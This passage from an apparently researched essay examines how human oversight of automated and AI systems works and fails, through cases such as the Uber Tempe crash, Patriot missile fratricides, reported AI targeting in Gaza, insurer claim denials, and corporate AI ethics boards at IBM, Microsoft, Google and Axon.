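Asking people only about actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to a customer, could make better use of their limited attention. These made up about 0.8% of actions in the same data, and people would probably read so few requests more carefully. But Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data to check every label. Reversible actions can also do lasting damage if nobody notices them. For example, a programmer can undo a subtle fault in a payment system within minutes, but only once someone has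 found it.

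## Investigations of failures where a person was nominally in charge

Logs seldom record what a reviewer was looking at when she missed an error, or why she missed it. When someone dies or a case goes to court, investigators can sometimes establish what she could see, how much time she had and who designed her job.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat as the human on the loop, there to watch the system and take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

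| Seconds before impact | Car | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Places her partly in its lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
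| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second pause because false alarms might make the car brake violently. They relied on the driver to intervene during the pause, but the car did not signal to the driver that it had begun. A driver who waited for the alert would have had a fifth of a second to react.

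The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when Herzberg had just entered the neighbouring lane. Full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. Investigators who visited the site at night found the street lighting sufficient. Vasquez could therefore have prevented the death, but only if she had already been watching the road. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console, where she had put her phone. Records from a video service showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

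The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", but that label may not fit exactly. The classic experiments gave people competing tasks, whereas nobody had asked Vasquez to stream a show, and the NTSB also described her behaviour as deliberate. Still, the automation made the behaviour easy to sustain. About 23 minutes before the crash, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road, and nothing happened. In an ordinary car, she would probably have drifted out of her lane.

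Uber had also made Vasquez's job harder by cutting the crew of each car from two people to one about five months earlier, which let it run more cars. The remaining person had to watch the road and also record unusual events on a tablet. A camera filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the videos, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos, and Uber had given her a performance award.

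Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber's software could not anticipate pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, so that task was left to the drivers, whom Uber had trained to expect them. Bainbridge had described the same division of work in industrial plants, where operators were left with the tasks that engineers had not managed to automate.

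The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. By regulation, the agency does not assign fault or blame.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Her lawyers argued that she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on the passenger seat, and that Uber should have kept a second person in the car. She had earlier told investigators that she was using the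 tablet, but its data showed no interaction at that time. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Uber had in fact combined two jobs into hers, though keeping her eyes on the road was certainly the most important part.

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alerted drivers who looked away for several seconds. It also changed the software, and in Uber's own simulation the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, early enough that the driver's attention would not have mattered.

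### Patriot missiles and allied aircraft

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. These modes correspond to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an army psychologist who worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, argues that this mode was unsuited to the crowded lower airspace where Patriots operate.

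During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The system sent an identification request and got no reply, because the Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen.

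The crew had a minute, far longer than Vasquez had, but they had little to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider airspace. They also lacked one of the codes that identified coalition aircraft. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from around the world rather than just those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met those criteria.

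The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But if the aircraft had been a missile, waiting could have killed them, so in terms of the break-even condition they had good reason to treat failing to fire at a real missile as the worse mistake. US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence and had not been negligent, and nobody faced charges or discipline (American Forces Press Service, 2004).

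Commanders then tried to give people more control by leaving the launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. Later in the campaign, interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, this had the same effect as an order to fire. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor instead homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

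Hawley thinks the director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. White's father, a former combat pilot, also said he did not hold the operators responsible, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

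The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. The two mistaken shootings amounted to only one per 20,500 sorties, but they made up 18% of the 11 engagements, the share that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Even a system that very rarely mistakes a friend for an enemy can be wrong in a large share of its alarms when almost everything in the sky is friendly.

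The 18% also leaves out any false tracks on which crews held their fire, so it isn't the error rate of the Patriot's classifications. The Defense Science Board judged the missile defence a substantial success. Eight of the nine missiles were confirmed as intercepted, the ninth was probably intercepted, and none caused damage or deaths. The board accepted that crews would need a largely automatic system in a heavy missile attack, but recommended more operator control for conditions like those in Iraq.

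American policy already required "positive human control" over such weapons. Hawley writes that nobody ever clearly defined the phrase and that in practice a "warm body" at the controls could satisfy it. He considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be, in effect, fully automated. Hawley had warned the Army about this in 1992, so he was not a neutral judge of whether it should have listened. However, the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised training that taught crews to trust the system.

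The Army later added checks before firing and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. The Air Force took away the units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. That restriction made another mistaken shooting less likely, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask permission. In 2013 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still found operators' training inadequate for complex engagements.

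### Target selection in Gaza

The evidence about the Israeli army's use of AI in Gaza comes mainly from journalists' interviews rather than an official inquiry. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, an article for +972 Magazine, that the army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants whom it could kill.

According to the extract published by Longreads (2024), early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and said officers typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to confirm that the target was male.

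The magazine put the system's error rate at about 10%, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). If that is right, about one in ten people on the list did not belong there even by the army's own criteria. Checking whether the target was male could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man with no connection to a militant group. The officers had the authority to reject a target, but this check gave them no way to recognise most of the errors.

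Israel's AI targeting systems were built partly for speed. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* reports that such systems generated more targets in a day than people could produce in a year. An office that suddenly produces targets that fast must hire many more reviewers, leave most of the targets unused or spend less time reviewing each one.

The Israeli military replied that the system's output is only advisory and that people still make the key decisions. This does not necessarily contradict the sources, because an officer who approves a strike after 20 seconds has formally made the decision, although the system's output largely determined it. The dispute is mainly about how typical such brief checks were, and outsiders would need records of individual approvals to settle it. Interviews with a few truthful officers can show that the practice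 existed, but not how common it was.

### American policy on human judgement over weapons

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. A system that only recommends targets doesn't meet this definition, even if someone checks its recommendations only briefly. The directive's extra reviews for autonomous weapons would therefore not have covered a system like the one reported in Gaza.

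People also disagree about how to define autonomous weapons, a problem that *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) addresses. Meanwhile, in June 2026 President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). In early October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a memo with deadlines for setting it up.

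A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but that does not make them law. Whatever rules apply, "appropriate" judgement could mean as little as "positive human control" unless somebody specifies what an operator must know and how much time she must have.

### Refusals by health insurers

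American health insurers have faced similar accusations about doctors who sign refusals. In March 2023 ProPublica reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, which compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments Cigna considered acceptable for it. If they didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor to refuse. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described signing off refusals in batches without opening the files.

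Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting software rather than AI, and that it sped up payments. The company also said the system did not deny anyone care because the reviews took place after treatment, but a refusal at that stage can still leave the patient with the bill. Patients sued in California in July 2023, arguing that Cigna had promised them a doctor's judgement. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to continue.

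The case against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. Families sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company used these estimates to cut off payment against the advice of patients' doctors. STAT, a health news outlet, reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. If so, staff were formally free to depart from the algorithm but had a strong reason not to. UnitedHealth says the tool only informs people about what care a patient may need and doesn't make coverage decisions.

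The families also allege that the algorithm is wrong 90% of the time, but their evidence does not establish this. Patients who appealed won in more than 90% of cases, but by the families' own account only about 0.2% of patients appeal, or about two per 1,000 refusals. People who are confident of winning are probably the most likely to appeal, so the results are weak evidence about the other 998 refusals. The low appeal rate is itself a concern, because it means this safeguard reaches hardly anyone.

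In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let the families pursue breach of contract and breach of good faith. The company's documents had said that clinical staff and physicians made the decisions. An insurer that promises its customers human judgement may therefore be contractually bound to provide it, even where no AI law requires it. Neither this ruling nor the one on Cigna established what happened, because at that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim.

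### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that when an automated system fails, people can blame the nearest operator, even if that operator had little control over the failure. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

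| Case | Time to decide | Consequences for the person | Consequences for the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | 2 to 4 seconds if attentive | Criminal conviction | Official criticism, but no criminal charge |
| Patriot, Tornado | About a minute | None | Inquiry criticised training, rules and equipment |
| Patriot, F/A-18 | Short | Board recommended a reprimand | Army changed training and oversight |
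| Gaza | About 20 seconds, by one source's account | None reported for the officers | Public criticism, which the army disputes |
| Cigna | 1.2 seconds on average, by ProPublica's account | Doctors are not the target of the lawsuit | Lawsuit |

The Tempe case only partly fits Elish's idea. Vasquez was the only person convicted, and Uber's decisions had left her as the last safeguard. But she could have prevented the death by watching the road, so she had more control than the people Elish's idea describes. The F/A-18 case fits better. The tactical director gave an order that sounded cautious, but it caused a launch because of the mode the system was in. In the Tornado case, by contrast, investigators spread responsibility across the computer's criteria, the training, the missing equipment and several other factors, and no one person took the blame.

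Who gets blamed seems to depend partly on who is assigning the blame. A safety investigator can list many causes, but a prosecutor has to prove a case against a particular defendant, and it is easier to show that one driver was looking at her phone than that a company's staffing decisions amounted to a crime. Patients who want their money back sue the insurer because it promised to cover them and has the money.

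The public may also tend to blame the person. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues gave people descriptions of fatal crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one had made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one, but when both had, they blamed the human more than the machine. In the Tempe crash, too, both the software and Vasquez failed.

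The reviewers protected their organisations differently in the Gaza and insurance cases, where the army and UnitedHealth answered criticism of their systems by pointing out that people made the decisions. This is closer to Green's worry that human oversight makes a doubtful system easier to defend. This defence works before anyone is blamed and doesn't depend on the reviewer suffering any consequences.

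### Successes that nobody investigates

We can't tell from these cases how often human oversight fails, because investigators and journalists look for failures. No agency investigates when a driver looks up in time and brakes for a pedestrian, when a Patriot crew doubts a symbol and holds its fire, or when a doctor opens a claim and pays it.

Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In one of them, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the test car's driver took over to avoid it but steered into a parked car. That intervention may have prevented a head-on collision, but it appears in the list only because the car hit something.

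Organisations could record more of these successes. Uber's tablet already asked drivers who had taken over to press "Critical" if the situation was potentially dangerous. A company could replay those moments in a simulation to estimate how many would have ended in a crash if the driver hadn't taken over, and compare that number with the number of dangerous moments that drivers missed. It would have to look for the misses in the sensor data, because a driver who didn't notice the danger wouldn't have pressed anything.

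## How ethics boards are designed, and what their members report

Reviewers generally work with a product that other people have already designed, tested and bought. Rafaela Vasquez, the driver in the Tempe crash, for example, could not reverse Uber's decision to put only one person in each test car. An ethics board can question those earlier choices, and if it has the power, it can reject a product before any reviewer has to work with it.

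This matters most when a system is too unreliable to work alone and reviewers can't catch its errors, because a caseworker can only reject its recommendations one at a time.

A board can also look for patterns across thousands of decisions, provided someone audits them and gives it the results. Suppose one claim in ten for housing support comes from someone with irregular earnings, and the system wrongly recommends refusing 8% of these claims and 4% of all others. A caseworker who handles 80 claims a day will see, on average, about 0.6 wrong recommendations for people with irregular earnings and 2.9 for other people. Even if she recognised every one, she might conclude that irregular earnings were not a problem. A board with an audit of 10,000 claims could compare 80 errors in the 1,000 claims from people with irregular earnings with 360 in the other 9,000, and see that the error rate is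 twice as high for the first group.

### Choices in setting up a board

*How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, describes five choices a company has to make about its board: responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision rules and resources. The paper is mainly about companies that develop the most advanced AI systems.

A board's responsibilities can be broad, such as advising the company's directors on strategy, including whether to work with the military, or narrow, such as overseeing the release of individual products. It can also interpret the company's ethical principles or hear from employees who want to report wrongdoing. Schuett and colleagues warn that if a board helps to assess risks, other teams may rely on it and assess them less thoroughly. This resembles automation complacency, except that people rely on colleagues instead of a machine. This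 reliance does the most damage if the board only has time for a quick look.

The legal structure largely determines who can get rid of the board. An internal board consists of employees, who know the company and can learn things informally, but management can dismiss them or close the board. An external board is a separate legal entity that works for the company under a contract. It is more independent but slower to learn what is happening inside the company, and few companies want to give outsiders that much power.

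A contract can make an external board's decisions binding, but a company that breaks it would typically have to pay compensation, and the board could not force it to withdraw the product. Rights under company law are stronger. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a majority of the company's directors, though it can influence a product only through the directors it chooses.

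Existing boards have between 5 and 22 members, and the time they spend varies widely. Axon, a company that makes Tasers and police cameras, paid members of its former ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, or $15,000 for a year with the two scheduled meetings. Two meetings may be enough to discuss a company's general direction, but not to review a new product every month. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, work part-time for a reported six-figure salary. Higher pay allows members to spend more time on the work, but it also gives them more to lose if they lose their position. Meta reduces this problem by funding the board through a trust, several years in advance.

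Decision rules can matter as much as the choice of members. Suppose a board has nine members and needs a two-thirds majority to act. If products go ahead unless the board objects, an objection needs six votes, so four members can let a product through. If products wait until the board approves them, the same four members can stop one. These two rules correspond to levels 6 and 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Who can call a meeting also matters, because a board that meets only when the company asks can't respond to an emergency.

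The last choice is what resources the board gets, especially information. A company can withhold bad results, send them late or bury them in a long document, and some of this can be unintentional. A board can protect itself by talking to employees directly, hiring outside experts and comparing what managers tell it with what auditors find. Without such sources, even a board with a binding vote has little of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

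### One product, two boards

Suppose a company wants to sell its housing-support system to local governments, and its engineers suspect that the system treats people with irregular earnings unfairly. The table shows how an advisory board and a board with a veto would each handle the product.

| Stage | How management can get around an advisory board | How management can get around a veto |
|---|---|---|
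| Submission | Consult the board only after customers have signed contracts | Describe the product as "document sorting", which doesn't require review |
| Evidence | Show only the average accuracy | Show only the average accuracy, with more reason to hide bad results |
| Decision | Thank the board for its advice and launch anyway | Make small changes and resubmit until the board approves |
| After launch | Make the system stricter without telling the board | Make the system stricter under the old approval |
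| Next year | Stop consulting the board | Replace members, cut the budget or rewrite the board's charter |

The veto prevents the company from launching the product against the board's advice, which is the easiest way to bypass the board. Other ways remain unless the company also blocks them, for example by making the sales team wait for the board's written approval and by requiring a new review after every important change.

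A veto can even make a board less effective if it encourages teams to avoid the board. The share of harmful products that a board stops is

*s* × *r* × *c*

where *s* is the share of harmful products that reach the board, *r* is the share of those that it recognises as harmful, and *c* is the share of its objections that take effect. A veto raises *c* to 100%, but *s* and *r* may fall if teams become evasive.

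Suppose a company proposes ten harmful products a year. An advisory board sees nine, recognises 70% of those as harmful and persuades the executives 60% of the time, so it stops nearly four. A board with a veto sees only four and recognises half of those, because teams avoid it and tell it less, so it stops two. If it saw and recognised as many as the advisory board, it would stop more than six. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones, but they illustrate why a board can't be judged by its formal powers alone.

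### IBM's board

IBM (2024) described its internal board for the board's fifth anniversary. The Policy Advisory Committee, a group of the company's most senior leaders, oversees the board. Each business unit has "focal points", employees who are the first to assess a proposed use of AI. They consider what data it needs, who will use it and where, and whether someone could put it to a harmful secondary use. They deal with some risks themselves and forward projects to the board when they think it necessary. The assessment ends with safeguards for the project.

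This arrangement lets a small board cover a very large company, but it makes *s* depend on the focal points. They work in the business units whose projects they assess, so they understand the technology and the customers but may find it awkward to delay a colleague's project. The board also combines expertise with a business interest in the projects. Its members in 2024 included the general manager in charge of product management for IBM's data and AI software.

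IBM lists adapting existing procedures among its best practices. The company extended its privacy programme to cover AI, which let it reuse many of the programme's processes and systems. This probably makes the board harder to avoid than a separate committee would be.

IBM calls the board's mission "governance and decision-making", but does not say whether the board can stop a project against a business unit's wishes, how often the senior leaders reverse its decisions, or how many projects it has reviewed, changed or refused. IBM does report training more than 600 technology suppliers in ethics by the end of 2023. The account also promotes watsonx.governance, software that IBM sells to other companies for managing AI risks. Customers may reasonably want software from a company that has tried its own methods, which gives IBM a commercial reason to describe those methods favourably.

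### Microsoft's reviews of sensitive uses

Microsoft publishes more about its reviews. Employees must report a planned use of AI if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A system that prioritises patients for healthcare meets the first criterion, as would the housing-support system.

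A specialist team then reviews the case and sets requirements for the product. According to Microsoft's 2024 *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, cases with a particularly high impact also go to a Sensitive Uses Panel, whose members include experts in human rights, social science, privacy and security. The Responsible AI Council, led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sits above them. Microsoft said in 2023 that a committee of its board of directors oversees the whole programme.

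The Council holds quarterly oversight meetings, and its members are vice presidents from across the business, including sales, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Unlike many advisory boards, they have the authority to change a product. But they are also responsible for the company's growth, so the Council is better described as management overseeing itself than as an independent check.

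Microsoft's sensitive-use team had received more than 900 cases by the time of the 2024 report and more than 1,900 by the middle of 2026. Over 450 of these came between July 2025 and June 2026, or nearly two per working day. Of those, more than 30% involved AI agents or similarly autonomous systems, and nearly 30% concerned systems Microsoft built for particular customers. Over the same 12 months, Microsoft also reviewed almost 2,500 generative AI products and features before release.

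The published examples are of products that changed during review. One is Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. The reviewers worried that a draft might include findings the radiologist had not made. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the product team left the feature off by default in response to the reviewers' requirements, and kept drafts out of a patient's record until the radiologist had reviewed and signed them.

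Another example is Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars. It must ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. Microsoft also limited Cowork to data the user can already access and made it refuse requests to evaluate individual employees.

In both cases, the company relied partly on a person to catch the system's errors. This shifts some of the risk from the product's reviewers to its users. In Anthropic's study of permission requests, most of the testers approved a dangerous command. A board that requires human approval should therefore ask, as Green would, for evidence that the approvers catch mistakes. Limits on what the agent can do are probably more reliable than human approval, because they don't depend on anyone's attention.

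### What Microsoft has refused

Microsoft has occasionally made public its refusals to provide face recognition. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that the company declined to provide real-time face recognition to a police department in California. According to Claims Journal (2019), Brad Smith said at a 2019 conference that Microsoft had also turned down a deal to put face recognition on cameras throughout the capital of a country that the nonprofit Freedom House rated as not free. Smith said the cameras would have suppressed freedom of assembly there.

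Smith also said that Microsoft had accepted a request from an American prison, after concluding that the setting was limited and that face recognition would make the prison safer. The two decisions suggest that someone considered where the technology would be used in each case. But Claims Journal doesn't identify who made the decisions, and Smith, as president, might have refused the deal in the capital without any review process.

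In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a system for companies to disclose how they manage AI risks, Microsoft describes a category of "restricted uses", which its Office of Responsible AI defines and updates. When Microsoft deploys other companies' AI applications, it does not allow these uses, so they never reach a case-by-case decision.

Microsoft breaks down its 450 recent cases by technology and type of customer but not by outcome, so outsiders can't tell how many products the reviewers stopped or substantially changed, or how often an executive overruled them. The count is even harder to interpret than an override rate, which at least includes the number of rejections. A low number of refusals would also be ambiguous, since it could mean that reviewers approve everything or that teams have learned not to propose products the reviewers would refuse.

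### Interviews with people who work with review boards

Companies choose which examples to publish, so researchers have also questioned employees in confidence. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, universities, governments and nonprofits. They chose people with practical experience over executives and marketing staff. Eight of the 17 worked with a committee that reviewed algorithms.

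| Sector | Boards | What they reviewed | Boards that could stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 2 | Everything, more thoroughly if the risk was higher | 2 |
| Health | 4 | Everything (two boards), documents only (one), or what developers submitted (one) | 3 |
| Government | 1 | Projects, more thoroughly if the risk was higher | 0 |
| Technology | 1 | Documents only | 0 |

Boards in finance and health had more power than the others, but they worked differently. In finance, the reviewers were risk officers who sat on the board as part of their job. They mostly reviewed documents on their own schedules instead of meeting. A low-risk model could get approval almost instantly, while a complex one took two weeks to a month.

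Three of the four health boards relied on volunteers, and their members brought a wider range of expertise, including medicine, ethics, privacy and law. At one organisation, approving a system that used electronic health records could take more than a year, including several checks that each took three to seven weeks. A delay this long may prevent harm, but it also makes patients wait for systems that would help them.

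Banks already had specialists who checked financial models, so they could extend an existing procedure to AI, which may explain part of the difference. Ten of the 17 interviewees named integration with existing procedures as a condition for success, more than named any other condition. IBM drew a similar lesson from its privacy programme.

Six interviewees named senior leaders' support as a factor, and three considered it the most important one. Leaders who cared tended to provide staff, money and attention. Hadley and colleagues paraphrase one interviewee's view as "If your boss cares, you care." Relying on this support makes a board vulnerable to a change of boss, especially if its powers aren't written down.

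The most common difficulty was a tension between responsible AI and profit, which 13 of the 17 described. Seven said colleagues thought reviews lost money because they slowed development, and three worried that companies would cut this work in a downturn. Two people from finance and health disagreed and said their organisations would not compromise even when reviews were expensive. A bank or hospital may have more to lose from a public failure than a software company does, which could make reviews easier to justify there.

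These numbers count the people who raised a subject and don't measure how much it affected their boards. The sample was small and probably unusual. Hadley and colleagues contacted 35 people, partly through a conference on fairness in algorithms, professional groups on social media and recommendations from earlier interviewees. People who attend such a conference are likely to know and care more about review boards than most of their colleagues. The sample included only two finance boards, so the contrast with health is a useful hypothesis but may not hold across the two sectors.

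The interviews also can't show how common boards are. A larger 2022 survey that Hadley and colleagues cite found that 56% of more than 850 organisations relied only on a chief data officer or someone in a similar role to make sure they used AI responsibly. One person can decide faster than a committee, and everyone knows who is responsible. But interviewees said that one person may lack the range of knowledge needed, have a conflict of interest or leave.

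Almost no interviewees could define success for a board. Some organisations counted reviews or approvals, which measures how busy a board is. One finance board measured success by the absence of public failures, though a company may have none because it was lucky or because nobody noticed its failures. Interviewees worried that employers often dismiss people in these roles early because the harm they prevent is invisible and they do poorly on measures designed for programmers.

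### Whether boards are ethics washing

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for companies that adopt ethical principles or set up a board mainly to look responsible, without changing what they build. Several facts support the charge. Three of the eight boards in the interviews had no power to stop a project. Four interviewees said the use of responsible AI for marketing or show was a problem. IBM and Microsoft publicise their reviews but do not disclose how often those reviews end in refusal.

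Defenders of advisory boards reply that the boards influence projects early, in ways that leave few traces. A project is easiest to change while it is still a plan, before a team has spent a year on it and promised it to customers. Several of the interviewees wanted boards to be involved from the planning stage for this reason. If an engineer mentions an idea to a board member, hears objections and drops it, there is no record of a refusal. A board that handles these early conversations well might never need to reject a finished product.

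Companies can also have good reasons to keep the details of each case confidential. Publishing every rejected idea would reveal a company's plans to competitors, and its engineers might stop asking for advice. These reasons don't apply to publishing the number of refusals. Microsoft could report how many of its 450 cases it stopped or substantially changed without naming any products.

Interviews with insiders can't settle the dispute, even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose board members report that teams made the changes they asked for in 60 products. If the teams would have made 50 of those changes anyway, because a customer or a lawyer had raised the same concern, the board changed only ten products. The members can't easily tell which ten. They also don't know about products teams kept away from them, so they may overestimate how much of the company's work they influence.

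Insiders have reasons to be biased, too. A current member may want to believe that her work matters, and her job may depend on persuading others that it does. Someone who resigned in frustration may remember the board as less useful than it was. Researchers usually have to promise both anonymity before they will talk, so readers can't compare their accounts with the company's records. Hadley and colleagues, for example, couldn't publish the names of most of the boards.

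A company that wanted to answer the charge could measure each factor in *s* × *r* × *c*. To estimate *s*, an auditor could take a random sample of launched products, pick out the harmful ones and check how many had gone to the board. To estimate *r*, the company could give its board fictitious proposals with known flaws, as airports test their screeners with images of knives. To estimate *c*, it could keep the original version of each proposal and have an outsider compare it with the launched product, although some changes might have happened without the board.

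## What happened when ethics boards objected

An ethics board and the company that created it usually want much the same thing. If a board approves 50 products that the executives also wanted to launch, outsiders can't tell whether it examined all 50 or none. Its authority can be seen only when it objects to something management wants to do. Such conflicts seldom become public, and the best-known ones involve boards that could only advise.

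### Google's external council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outside experts who were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as face recognition and fairness. They could give advice but had no power to block a product.

The first conflict was over who sat on the council. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition for her removal because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council and before it had met, Google dissolved it and said the company was "going back to the drawing board".

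The council never gave any advice, so nobody knows whether Google would have followed it. But the case shows that a board has little protection when it exists only because a company announced it. Google could close the council without anyone else's agreement. Google's employees, who had no formal role in the council, had more influence over what happened to it than its members did.

Google continued to review projects internally. In February 2025 it removed the promise in its AI principles not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. An external council might have objected to the change, though Google could have ignored it.

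### Axon's face recognition and Taser drones

Axon set up its ethics board in 2018, also as an advisory body. In its first report, in June 2019, the board advised against face recognition on police body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough and made more mistakes with women and people of colour. Axon agreed and said it would not sell face matching on its cameras "at this time". The advice was easy to follow because Axon did not have to withdraw a product that police forces were already using.

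The next serious conflict was over a drone armed with a Taser. Axon wanted to test it with a few police departments, but in spring 2022 the board voted eight to four against the trial. On 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones for schools, along with a network of live cameras. This plan was much larger than the trial the board had just rejected, and the board heard about it only shortly before the public did.

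The board published its objections the same day. On 5 June Axon paused the project, and on 6 June nine of the 12 members announced that they were resigning.

The private vote clearly didn't stop Axon. It is harder to know what did, because the board's public statement, outside criticism and the resignations all came within five days. The board members probably contributed, since reporters could write that the company's own advisers had opposed the idea. But the members could resign only once, and afterwards most of those who had voted against the drone no longer had inside knowledge of the company's plans. Axon then appointed a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council.

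Axon also returned to face recognition. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon called this early field research and argued that the technology had become much more accurate since 2019. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had resigned from Axon's former ethics board, told the Associated Press that police shouldn't use the technology without a clear indication of its benefits.

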